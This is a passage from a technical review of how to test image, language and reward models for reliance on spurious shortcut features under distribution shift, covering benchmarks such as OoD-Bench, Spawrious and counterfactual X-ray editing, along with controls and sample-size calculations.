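where $S$ contains the values found in only one distribution and $T$ those found in both. Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. The definition assumes equal label proportions, and Ye and colleagues suggest reweighting the samples when they differ.

For Colored MNIST with equally common colours, the correlation shift is how much the rate at which colour matches the label changes. It is 0.15 whether that rate falls from 85% to 70% or rises from 85% to 100%. Only the fall is a revealing shift, because it takes the rate below the 75% threshold. With the rise, a classifier that follows colour gains 15 points of accuracy. The measure therefore doesn't show whether a shift hurts a classifier that relies on the association.

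To estimate correlation shift and diversity shift on real data, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which distribution an example came from, given the image and its label. They then estimate the densities of the features it has learned. Their preprint, *OoD-Bench* (2021), also shows why a general measure of distance between datasets is no substitute. Reversing the colours in Colored MNIST, from an association of 0.1 in training to 0.9 in the test, gave an estimated correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. Maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance, was only 0.01 for this reversal of the shortcut, but 1.00 when the association stayed the same and the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training.

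Ye and colleagues estimate that diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17, which fits the positive lines that Salaudeen and colleagues found on three of those datasets. The results for ImageNet-V2 are harder to reconcile. Ye and colleagues estimate a non-trivial correlation shift between it and the original ImageNet, yet Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect line there. Both findings can be right if the associations moved too little, or in the wrong direction, to reveal reliance. The estimate also doesn't identify which features are core, so a scanner that blurs the lung could register as correlation shift too.

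Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. The 16 methods that Ye and colleagues tested averaged 39.8% accuracy on TerraIncognita, where diversity shift dominates, and 86.4% on a version of CelebA where correlation shift dominates. One might instead try to identify the shift by checking which methods improve accuracy.

| Method | Average of four datasets dominated by diversity shift | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
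|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| RSC | 71.1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |

All figures are out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in per cent. Correlation shift dominates in the last three datasets. VREx penalises differences in loss between training domains, and RSC hides the features a network uses most.

IRM and VREx nearly double ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST but make little difference on the two photographic datasets. Ye and colleagues report that no method consistently beats ERM on both kinds of shift, and they rank the methods by how often each falls outside ERM's error bar. That ranking is fragile because ERM's error bar on PACS is 0.0, so SagNet counts as beating ERM there with a lead of 0.1 points. SagNet ranks above ERM on the diversity datasets, although its average is slightly lower.

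Wiles and colleagues had more control because they created each shift themselves. On six image datasets, they chose one attribute as the label and another as a nuisance, and tested on data in which every combination was equally common. In training, they either correlated the two attributes, made some values of the nuisance rare, or left some out. They trained more than 85,000 models. When the attributes were correlated, CycleGAN, a network that alters each training image to show a different value of the nuisance, worked best. When some values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet worked best.

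This suggests that the shifts reduce accuracy in different ways, but the results vary too much between datasets to identify the cause of a fall. For example, pretraining did not help on Camelyon17, and random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on Camelyon17. A researcher therefore can't rule out a shortcut just because pretraining restores the lost accuracy.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) also uses this division. It describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the label and some features. In the X-ray example, the hospital's practice of taking images before or after treatment could be such a variable.

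### Shortcuts that an ideal predictor would ignore

The causes above involve no shortcut, but a trained classifier can also rely on a spurious feature where an ideal predictor would not need it. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* proves, for instance, that models can pick up spurious features even if only the distribution of inputs is biased. This is consistent with the covariate-shift argument, which applies only to ideal predictors.

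Nagarajan and colleagues asked why this happens in tasks that ought to be easy. In their tasks, the core feature determines the label perfectly, and the spurious feature takes two values and is independent of the core feature within each label. The full-feature and core-only predictors therefore always give the same answers. In one experiment, they added a two-valued "background colour" to handwritten digits and reversed its association with the label in the test. A linear classifier still became steadily less accurate as they strengthened the association in training.

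One cause is what Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. It affects the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1. They observed that larger training sets need larger weights, probably because larger sets contain more hard examples. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the core weights needed to classify every example without the spurious feature, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the size needed for the conflicting examples alone. Because there are few conflicting examples, $\|w_{\min}\|$ is much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. The classifier therefore gets the smallest total weights by using the spurious feature for much of the aligned majority and small core weights for the rest.

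With spurious values of $\pm1$ and $r = \|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the informal version of their theorem bounds the weight on the spurious feature by

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature lowers the margin of an aligned example by twice the weight, here at least 1.2, so an aligned example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and the same example is still classified correctly.

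The other cause, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. Suppose that the core feature always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and that the spurious feature equals it with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. The max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, approaches that solution very slowly. For weights that start at zero and an exponential loss, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight after time $t$ is

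$$\frac{w_{\text{sp}}}{w_{\text{core}}} = \frac{\ln(1+2pt) - \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)}{\ln(1+2pt) + \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, the ratio is 0.26 at $t = 100$ and 0.13 at $t = 10{,}000$, so training a hundred times longer only halves it. For $p = 0.5$, the ratio is zero throughout.

In this tiny dataset the core feature always outweighs the spurious one, so accuracy stays at 100% even after a complete reversal. At a ratio of 0.13, the spurious feature would have to be about eight times stronger than in training to cause an error. In some real images, however, the core signal is weak enough that a small spurious weight can change the prediction.

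To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control set with two copies of every training image, one with the spurious feature aligned and one with it conflicting. For the experimental set, they duplicated aligned examples until these outnumbered conflicting ones by ten to one. Duplicates add no new images, so any difference between the networks had to come from the proportions. On both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the networks trained on the skewed set were less robust to changes in the spurious feature. The CIFAR-10 control network was not completely robust either, which the researchers take as a hint of further causes.

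### Cats, dogs and an association that nobody recorded

Checking a list of known shortcuts can mislead, as another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random, so tint and label were uncorrelated. Only about one training image in 1,000 was green, or roughly 20 in all. When every test image was green, accuracy fell by 20 points or more. The fall was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

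The researchers found a hidden association in this case, so it is not purely one of too little data about green images. Each tinted image contains the photograph in both the blue and the green channel, at different strengths. The sum of the two channels is the same whatever the tint, but the difference, blue minus green, is a copy of the photograph at 90% strength in a blue image and a negative of that copy in a green one. A classifier that recognises animals partly from this difference does well on blue images but makes errors on green ones.

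So a feature with an unstable relation to the label caused the fall in accuracy. But that feature was a pattern in the difference between channels, and a table of tints against labels would have shown no association. This explanation is an informal argument based on linear classifiers, and other mechanisms may have contributed.

### Features that are unrelated to the label

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) study a model in which core features determine the label perfectly and background features are independent of it. They prove that a two-layer network still learns the background features, and that its loss is close to zero on the training distribution but stays high on the shifted one.

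The mechanism depends on the network's neurons, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive. During training, each of the relevant neurons comes to respond mostly to one class. Training adjusts a neuron's weights only on examples that activate it. Examples of its own class push its weight on a background feature up, and examples of the other class push it down. Suppose the background feature averages 0.5 in both classes, and the neuron responds to 99% of its own class and 1% of the other. With equally common classes, the net push is proportional to

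$$\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times (0.99 - 0.01) = 0.245.$$

In a linear network, every example contributes, so the two pushes cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks hardly learn the background features.

The contamination does little harm as long as the background stays as it was in training. In the shifted distribution, the background values are negative instead of positive, which lowers the neuron's input. Sometimes the input falls below zero, and the neuron then stops passing on the core features as well. Since these negative values never occur in training, the theorem concerns a diversity shift. It does not show that uncorrelated features cause comparable harm when their values stay within the training range.

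Zhang and colleagues also tested larger networks. They used pretrained networks such as CLIP as teachers and trained new student networks of the same design to reproduce the teachers' internal representations. The students matched their teachers fairly well in distribution, but they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers on ImageNet-based tests. They did even worse on iWildCam and DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the students' lower robustness, because any such correlations in a teacher's representation should affect teacher and student alike.

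That argument is not conclusive, because a student can match its teacher on familiar images while relying on different features, including shortcuts that the teacher doesn't use. Still, the theorem alone shows that a network can lose accuracy because of a background feature that had no association with the label in training.

### Why removing the feature is an imperfect comparison

Khani and Liang show that deleting a suspected feature, retraining, and checking whether accuracy improves can give a misleading result. Suppose the true value to predict is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit this example predicts $2z_1$ if it can't use $s$, and $z_1 + s$ if it can.

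In terms of the core features, the second prediction is $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The true weight on $z_2$ is 2, so using the spurious feature brings the prediction closer to the truth whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. In that range, the feature happens to give a better guess about a direction the training data never covered, even though it adds no information beyond the core features.

Removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when the data are balanced. For almost any set of labels and spurious values, including sets in which the two are unrelated, Khani and Liang construct some core features for which removal raises the error and others for which it lowers it. In each construction, the labels and spurious values are the same in training and testing. A researcher therefore can't predict the effect of removal from the relation between the label and the spurious feature alone.

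The theorem covers linear regression without noise. The experiments with neural networks used unbalanced data and only 1,000 labelled examples. In one, the label was whether a celebrity wears lipstick, and the spurious feature was earrings. In the other, the label was the left digit of a pair, and the spurious feature was the right digit, which matched it in 90% of pairs.

| Test group | With the spurious feature | Without it |
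|---|---|---|
| Lipstick: everyone | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Lipstick and earrings | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Earrings only | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Digits: all pairs | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Matching digits | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Different digits | 53.4 | 64.1 |

All figures are accuracy in per cent.

Removal slightly lowers overall accuracy in both tasks but greatly raises it for the conflicting groups in the table. In the digit experiment, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, as we would expect if the gap came from directions that were absent from the smaller set.

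Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's dependence on another. In a linear example, Khani and Liang find that deleting one spurious feature raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. The celebrity photographs show a smaller effect of the same kind. The model correctly classified 37.0% of people with earrings but no lipstick when it could use both hair colour and earrings, but only 33.3% when it could not use hair colour. A researcher who deleted hair colour and saw that group's accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that hair colour had been harmless.

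### Controls

The most direct control is to change one association at a time. In Colored MNIST, that means using the same digits, label proportions and number of red and green images, and changing only which colour goes with which label. Keeping the colours equally common guards against the problem in the cats and dogs example, where the tint's frequency changed and an unrecorded association reversed with it. Keeping every colour within the training range also rules out the shift that Zhang and colleagues studied.

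The difficulty of the core feature must also stay fixed. Using the same core images in both versions of the test keeps it fixed, unless the edit hides or distorts them, as the bright line did in CIFAR-10.

Finally, the researcher needs a second model, trained without the association. Breaking the association is better than deleting the feature. The control set that Nagarajan and colleagues built breaks it by showing every image with each value of the spurious feature. The second model then sees the same core images and spurious values as the first, and its fall in accuracy estimates how much the shift lowers accuracy for other reasons. The following scores are invented.

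| | Association kept | Association broken | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the association | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Trained without it | 90 | 88 | 2 |

The first two columns of figures are accuracy in per cent, and the last is in percentage points.

Here the researcher can attribute about 13 of the 15 points to the association. If the second model had fallen from 90% to 78%, she could attribute only three. Training without the association may also change a model's starting accuracy, for the reasons Khani and Liang give, but this matters less because the comparison uses each model's fall instead of its final score.

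The subtraction assumes that the other causes would reduce both models' accuracy equally. That may be false, because a model that could rely on the drain may have learned less from the lung itself, and blurred images would then reduce its accuracy more. The researcher can check by blurring the images while leaving the association intact. If the two models lose different amounts of accuracy on that test, part of the 13 points may come from the blur.

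## How to build a test that meets the conditions

A researcher who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut needs test data in which the shortcut's association with the label has changed enough to reveal the reliance, while the core feature still predicts the label as it did in training. She can look for an event that changed the association, generate new images, or reweight or edit existing ones. All four approaches require her to identify the shortcut and estimate how strongly it predicts the label in the training data, because that strength determines how much the association has to change.

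### Natural interventions

A pandemic, which Salaudeen and colleagues suggest as a natural intervention, could produce a shift that reveals reliance on spurious features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, and that the hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. The appearance of the lungs gives the right diagnosis for 75% of patients, whichever machine took the image. Machine type is more accurate, so the full-feature predictor bases its diagnosis on that and is right 80% of the time.

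During a pandemic, the hospital avoids moving infectious patients, so it now uses portable machines for 85% of patients with pneumonia and 75% of those without. A model that predicts from the machine type is right for only 55% of patients, while one that predicts from the lungs is still right for 75%. The shift reveals reliance on the machine type, even though portable machines are still slightly more common among patients with pneumonia.

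The Covid X-ray collections from early in the pandemic were less helpful. Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* that there were few images of Covid patients, so researchers often pooled images from different machines, patient populations and clinical settings. Models trained on such a pool can learn to recognise the source of an image instead of the state of the lungs.

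Imaging Technology News describes the extreme case, in which every positive image comes from one dataset and every negative image from another. A research team trained several deep networks on a collection assembled the same way as those in published papers. The networks did well on held-out images from that collection but worse on an external one meant to represent new hospital systems. The held-out images could not have exposed reliance on source, because source predicted diagnosis perfectly in them. In the external images, the features that identified the original sources no longer indicated the diagnosis.

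The external test has weaknesses too. New hospitals also have unfamiliar machines and patients, which could account for part of the fall in performance. If the external positives and negatives also come from separate sources, that test contains its own shortcut. Even within one hospital, a pandemic changes the share of patients who are sick and possibly how their lungs look, so the researcher should at least compare results within each diagnosis. She also can't choose how much the association between the spurious feature and the diagnosis changes.

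### Generated images

She has that choice if she generates the images. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a benchmark of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. They filled in a prompt template with a breed, background, fur colour, pose and time of day, and gave the prompts to the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator sometimes left out the dog, so they used another model to caption each image and discarded images whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". They made 3,168 images for each combination of breed and background in each dataset, 152,064 in total.

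The table shows the backgrounds in one of the six versions, called O2O-Hard.

| Breed | Main background in training | Background in the test | Breed with that background in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Bulldog |

Each breed appears on its main background in 97% of its images in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a beach, which all breeds share. A classifier that used only the background would get 94% of the pooled training images right but every test image wrong. The 94% is made up of the 92% of images that show a main background and the quarter of the beach images that it would guess correctly.

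All the methods Lynch and colleagues compared reached 98% to 99% accuracy in distribution, but their out-of-distribution accuracies differed widely. The table gives results for a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | O2O-Hard | M2M-Hard | Average of all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
| CORAL | 79.7 | 68.0 | 77.5 |

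All figures are OOD accuracy in per cent.

CORAL beats ERM by 7.3 points on average, but led by less than one point on DomainBed. This is some evidence that DomainBed masked differences between the methods. IRM's lead over ERM is less secure, because with an 18-layer network IRM averaged 60.6% and ERM averaged 63.1%.

In M2M-Hard, bulldogs and dachshunds share two backgrounds in training, Labradors and corgis share two others, and the test swaps the backgrounds between the pairs. The training background therefore identifies the pair but not the breed. A network with 98% accuracy in distribution must have learned to distinguish the breeds within each pair, but it can still fail when the backgrounds change.

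Lynch and colleagues also examined ERM's errors and found that the most common one on O2O-Hard was labeling a dachshund as a Labrador, as we would expect from a network that associates snow with Labradors. This links the fall in accuracy to the background much more directly than the score does.

The backgrounds may not have caused all of the fall in accuracy on the benchmark. A generator may render a breed differently on snow than in a jungle, and a caption containing "dog" doesn't confirm that the image shows the right breed. Training a network on every breed against every background would show how accurately the breeds can be recognised in these images. Lynch and colleagues also chose the benchmark's final versions partly by how well ERM did on them, which may exaggerate ERM's disadvantage on the harder versions.

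They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation data from the training domains. Every method scored 98% or 99% in distribution, so that accuracy can be of little use for identifying settings that avoid the shortcut. Stanford HAI reports a related recommendation from the audit, that researchers consider other selection criteria when an evaluation doesn't reflect the intended use. A benchmark could supply a separate set of conflicting examples for choosing settings and keep the final test set untouched.

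Generated data would also make it easy to vary the size of the shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) criticises benchmarks for fixing the degree of shift in each dataset, which can make models look more or less robust than they are. Mixing aligned and conflicting images in several proportions would show the proportion at which a classifier that uses the background starts to do worse than one that doesn't.

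### Reweighting the data at hand

If the training hospital has recorded which patients had drains, its held-out images may already contain enough conflicting examples. The researcher weights each group by its desired share divided by its current share. The weights below give the first hospital from the earlier example the same group shares as the one that takes its X-rays before treatment.

| Group | Share at the first hospital | Share wanted | Weight |
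|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 40% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Pneumothorax only | 10% | 45% | 4.5 |
| Drain only | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Neither | 45% | 45% | 1 |

With these weights, the drain classifier scores 50% and the classifier that ignores drains 80%, as they did at the second hospital. The price is precision, because the result now depends heavily on the 10% of patients with a pneumothorax but no drain. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

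$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. For 1,000 patients it gives 395, so the weighted score is roughly as precise as an ordinary score from 395 patients.

Reweighting cannot create a missing group, so it would not help with the Covid collection where source and diagnosis always agreed. The method also assumes that the patients in a rare group represent those the researcher cares about. If doctors leave only small lung collapses undrained, giving those patients more weight weakens the association between drains and collapse, but it also makes the collapses in the test harder to detect on average.

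The tester should also check which association the resampling changes. *CIV-DG* (2026) subsampled the tissue images of Camelyon17 so that one value of an added variable was common at some hospitals and the other value was common at different hospitals, while the diagnoses stayed the same. This links the variable to the hospital, but it creates a shortcut only if the hospital or the variable also predicts the diagnosis.

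Three earlier methods in that experiment had average accuracies between 91.9% and 92.5% and worst-group accuracies between 67.8% and 69.9%. The differences are small, but the methods ranked in opposite order on the two measures, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would have picked the method with the lowest worst-group accuracy.

### Edited copies of real images

Editing an image tests reliance in the counterfactual sense. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, a method that can add a chest drain to an X-ray or remove one. It adds noise to the X-ray and then removes the noise in steps. At each step, a separate classifier that detects drains steers the image towards or away from having one. After a warm-up period, a mask confines the changes to the region where the new image differs most from the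 original.

To check whether the edits measure reliance, they trained pneumothorax classifiers on three sets of X-rays from the NIH collection, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. They tested each classifier on images with the same association between drain and diagnosis as its training data, and on a balanced set in which each combination of the two was equally common. They then edited every image in the balanced set, removing the drain if there was one and adding one if there wasn't, and recorded how much the classifier's confidence in a pneumothorax changed.

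| Pneumothoraces with a drain in training | AUC, same association | AUC, balanced set | Change when a drain is added | Change when a drain is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The last two columns give the average change in confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

The classifier in the middle row shows a drop without a deficit on real images. Its AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.73 on the balanced set, but that is still slightly better than the 0.71 scored by the classifier trained on balanced data. Comparing 0.73 with 0.71 would not have revealed any reliance on drains, even though adding a drain raises the first classifier's confidence by 0.10.

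Removing a drain had much less effect than adding one, perhaps because the removals were incomplete. Weng and colleagues' edits changed a shortcut detector's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers in another X-ray collection but only 0.22 for drains in the NIH images. If an edit leaves part of the drain visible, the test underestimates the model's reliance on drains.

The opposite error is to change more than the drain. A generator trained on data in which drains and disease go together might remove signs of the disease along with the drain. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training their drain detector only on patients with the disease. The classifier trained on balanced data offers a check, because its confidence should hardly change when the drain is edited out. It hardly changed for drains, but in their experiment on photographs of faces, where a smile was the shortcut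 for predicting age, the balanced classifier's confidence moved by 0.09 when they edited out a smile.

An edited test set doesn't need a diagnosis for each new patient, because the researcher only compares the classifier's outputs before and after the edit. It can also separate the effects of features that occur together. If pacemakers and text markers usually appear on the same X-rays, a fall in AUC on a balanced set doesn't show which of them the classifier uses, but editing one at a time can.

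When diagnoses are available, flipping the feature also produces a large revealing shift. If the researcher flips the drain in every image from the first hospital, the drain classifier's accuracy falls from 85% to 15%. The classifier that ignores drains stays at 80%, as long as the edits don't alter the lungs.

### How many examples the test needs

The sample size depends on how many examples the tested model and a reference model disagree on, since only those examples can make one model more accurate than the other. A sign test checks whether the reference model is right on these examples more often than the 50% expected by chance.

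Suppose the reference is right in a share $p = 0.6$ of disagreements, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the models were equally good, the observed share among $n$ disagreements would have mean 0.5 and standard deviation $0.5/\sqrt n$. The test therefore finds the reference better when the observed share exceeds

$$0.5 + 1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

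In fact the share has mean 0.6 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}/\sqrt n$. It exceeds the following value 80% of the time:

$$0.6 - 0.842 \times \frac{\sqrt{0.24}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.24}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 193.9,$$

or 194 disagreements. This uses a normal approximation. An exact binomial test needs about 200.

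The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $p$ and gives the size of the test set if the models disagree on 10% of images.

| Disagreements in which the reference is right | Disagreements needed | Test images needed | Reference's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 7,830 | 1 point |
| 60% | 194 | 1,940 | 2 points |
| 70% | 47 | 470 | 4 points |
| 80% | 20 | 200 | 6 points |

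If the models disagreed on only 2% of images, it would take 9,700 images to get 194 disagreements. Collecting conflicting examples takes far fewer images than enlarging an ordinary test set, because the disagreements are concentrated in those examples. The researcher has to choose them by the recorded label and feature. If she keeps only the cases that the tested model gets wrong, the reference model will appear better regardless of what either model relies on.

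The calculation assumes that the examples are independent. The CXR14 collection has more than three X-rays per patient on average, and several images of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. When there are more than two labels, the researcher leaves out disagreements in which both models are wrong.

#### What can serve as the reference

The core-only predictor would be the ideal reference, but it isn't available for most real tasks. The closest substitute is usually a network of the same design trained on data in which the association is broken, such as the balanced classifier for drains. If the researcher can mask the spurious feature, she can instead train the network on masked inputs, such as the grey digits in Colored MNIST.

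She could also run the tested network on copies of the images with the drain removed. Its answers then can't depend on the drain, but a network that has learned to expect drains will probably miss too many pneumothoraces on them. Radiologists are another possibility, if they read the images without knowing the treatment and the true diagnosis comes from another source.

A substitute reference makes the result harder to interpret. A reference trained on a small balanced set may be poor at reading lungs and score lower than a network that relies on drains. If the reference does not score higher, that is therefore only weak evidence that the tested network is free of the shortcut. If it does score higher, it might simply be the better model. To check this, the researcher compares the two on aligned examples or ordinary ID data. If the tested network scores higher there but lower on conflicting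 examples, the suspected feature is a more likely explanation, and the controls from the previous section can help confirm it.

### A benchmark built on the opposite principle

*NICO++* argues for large covariate shift and little concept shift, because covariate shift makes the task difficult while a stable relation between images and labels keeps it solvable. According to its supplement, a good benchmark also needs many distinct domains, and each category needs informative features that appear in all of them. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have only four domains each, so researchers usually train on three and test on the fourth, which the supplement describes as a compromise. NICO++ contains about 200,000 images, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*.

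A revealing shift changes what the spurious feature indicates but keeps the core feature's relationship to the label the same, so the test remains solvable. If a test changed which shapes count as dogs, every classifier would fail and the scores would reveal nothing about shortcuts. A single measure of concept shift may not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

Spawrious shows that the two principles can be compatible. A person who sees the whole photograph gives a dachshund the same label on a mountain and in snow, so the relation between the complete image and the label stays the same while the relation between background and breed changes. The covariate-shift argument against a revealing shift doesn't apply because dachshunds in snow never occur in training. Classifiers with equal in-distribution accuracy can label these images differently, and the test shows which rule each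 one learned.

A benchmark with little concept shift can therefore expose shortcuts in trained networks if its new combinations pair objects with backgrounds associated with other labels. Showing each animal in many unfamiliar places doesn't guarantee this, because a new background may not be associated with any wrong label.

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Natural intervention | Does the model remain accurate after a change that really happened? |
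| Generated images | Which training methods learn to ignore a known shortcut? |
| Reweighted data | How accurate would the model be if the groups had different shares? |
| Edited copies | Does the model's output depend on this feature? |
| Large covariate shift with little concept shift | Does the model recognise familiar objects in unfamiliar settings? |

### Models trained on data that nobody outside can inspect

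The same test can reveal spurious reliance in one model but not in another, because the full-feature predictor depends on the training distribution. In the original Colored MNIST, the full-feature predictor follows colour. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* adds a training domain in which colour matches the label only 20% of the time, which lowers the average match rate to 63% if the domains are equally large. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, so the full-feature predictor now follows shape, and the original test domain no longer separates it from the core-only predictor.

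Pretraining has a similar effect, except that the researcher did not choose the extra data. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already processed images of many dog breeds before training on Spawrious begins. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that the usual protocol may leak information about the test data, and pretraining is one possible route. A high score is then weaker evidence of what the network learned from the training domains.

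*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, ICLR 2025) splits the DomainBed test data by how closely a pretrained model's representation of each image matches its representation of the correct label's text. Recent domain generalization methods did well on the images with a close match, but every method tested struggled on the rest. This split shows which images pretraining had already taught the model to match with their labels. It doesn't show whether an image's spurious features agree or conflict with its label, so low accuracy on the poorly matched images isn't evidence of a shortcut.

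The problem is greater for vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of captioned images and can classify a new image by comparing it with the names of the labels, without training on the task. These are the weakest correlations that Salaudeen and colleagues found for such models on the OODSelect subsets of each dataset:

| Dataset | Weakest correlation |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
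| PACS | 0.78 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

All are positive, but Salaudeen and colleagues do not interpret this as robustness, because the models may have trained on both the ID images and the subsets (many of the datasets are public) or on neither. In either case, the plot doesn't compare a training distribution with a shifted one. OODSelect also chose the images using the errors of models trained on data from particular hospitals or cameras, and there is no obvious reason why a vision-language model would have learned the same shortcuts.

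A better test starts from a shortcut that the model's own training data probably contain. Wang, Lin and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs for testing CLIP models. For each species, it separates photographs with a common background, such as polar bears on snow, from those with an unusual one, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models were markedly less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, while networks trained on ImageNet were more robust to the change.

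The test puts the background in conflict with the usual association. The ImageNet networks are a partial reference, since a background that made the animals harder to see should affect those networks too. However, the researchers used a CLIP model's errors to choose the backgrounds, which biases the comparison against CLIP. The ImageNet networks may rely on other backgrounds that the test doesn't include.

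When the training data are secret, the most direct option is to edit the input, because the researcher can measure the change in output without knowing how often the feature appeared with the label. If she can train the model further, she can also plant an association of known strength between a feature and the label, as Weng and colleagues did with drains. That experiment shows how readily the model learns the planted shortcut, but not which shortcuts it already had.

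### Language models and reward models

The same check applies to text, and the *UNMASK* experiments on BERT and RoBERTa pass it because Ravuru and Srivastava used conflicting examples as well as rewritten sentences. The training set, MNLI, was available, so they could also measure how strongly each cue predicted its label. With a large commercial language model, a researcher may be able to test the model on rewritten sentences but not measure how strongly each cue predicts its label in the training data.

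Reward models are a harder case. They learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use their scores to train language models. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs, while a model that judged only the content would agree with them 65% of the time, whichever answer was longer. Always choosing the longer answer would then give higher ID accuracy than judging the content, and collecting more pairs from the same annotators would not change that.

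If she selects pairs so that people preferred the longer answer in exactly half of them, choosing by length scores 50% and judging the content still scores 65%, so the balanced set is revealing. A set containing only pairs in which the shorter answer is better would need the smallest sample, but it isn't necessary.

Editing an answer's length takes more care than erasing a chest drain from an X-ray, because a longer answer may be better for what it adds. If a cut removes something the reader needed, the reward model should lower the score. A fairer edit pads the worse answer with repetition and leaves the better one unchanged. If the reward model now scores the padded answer higher, it is responding to length beyond what the content justifies.
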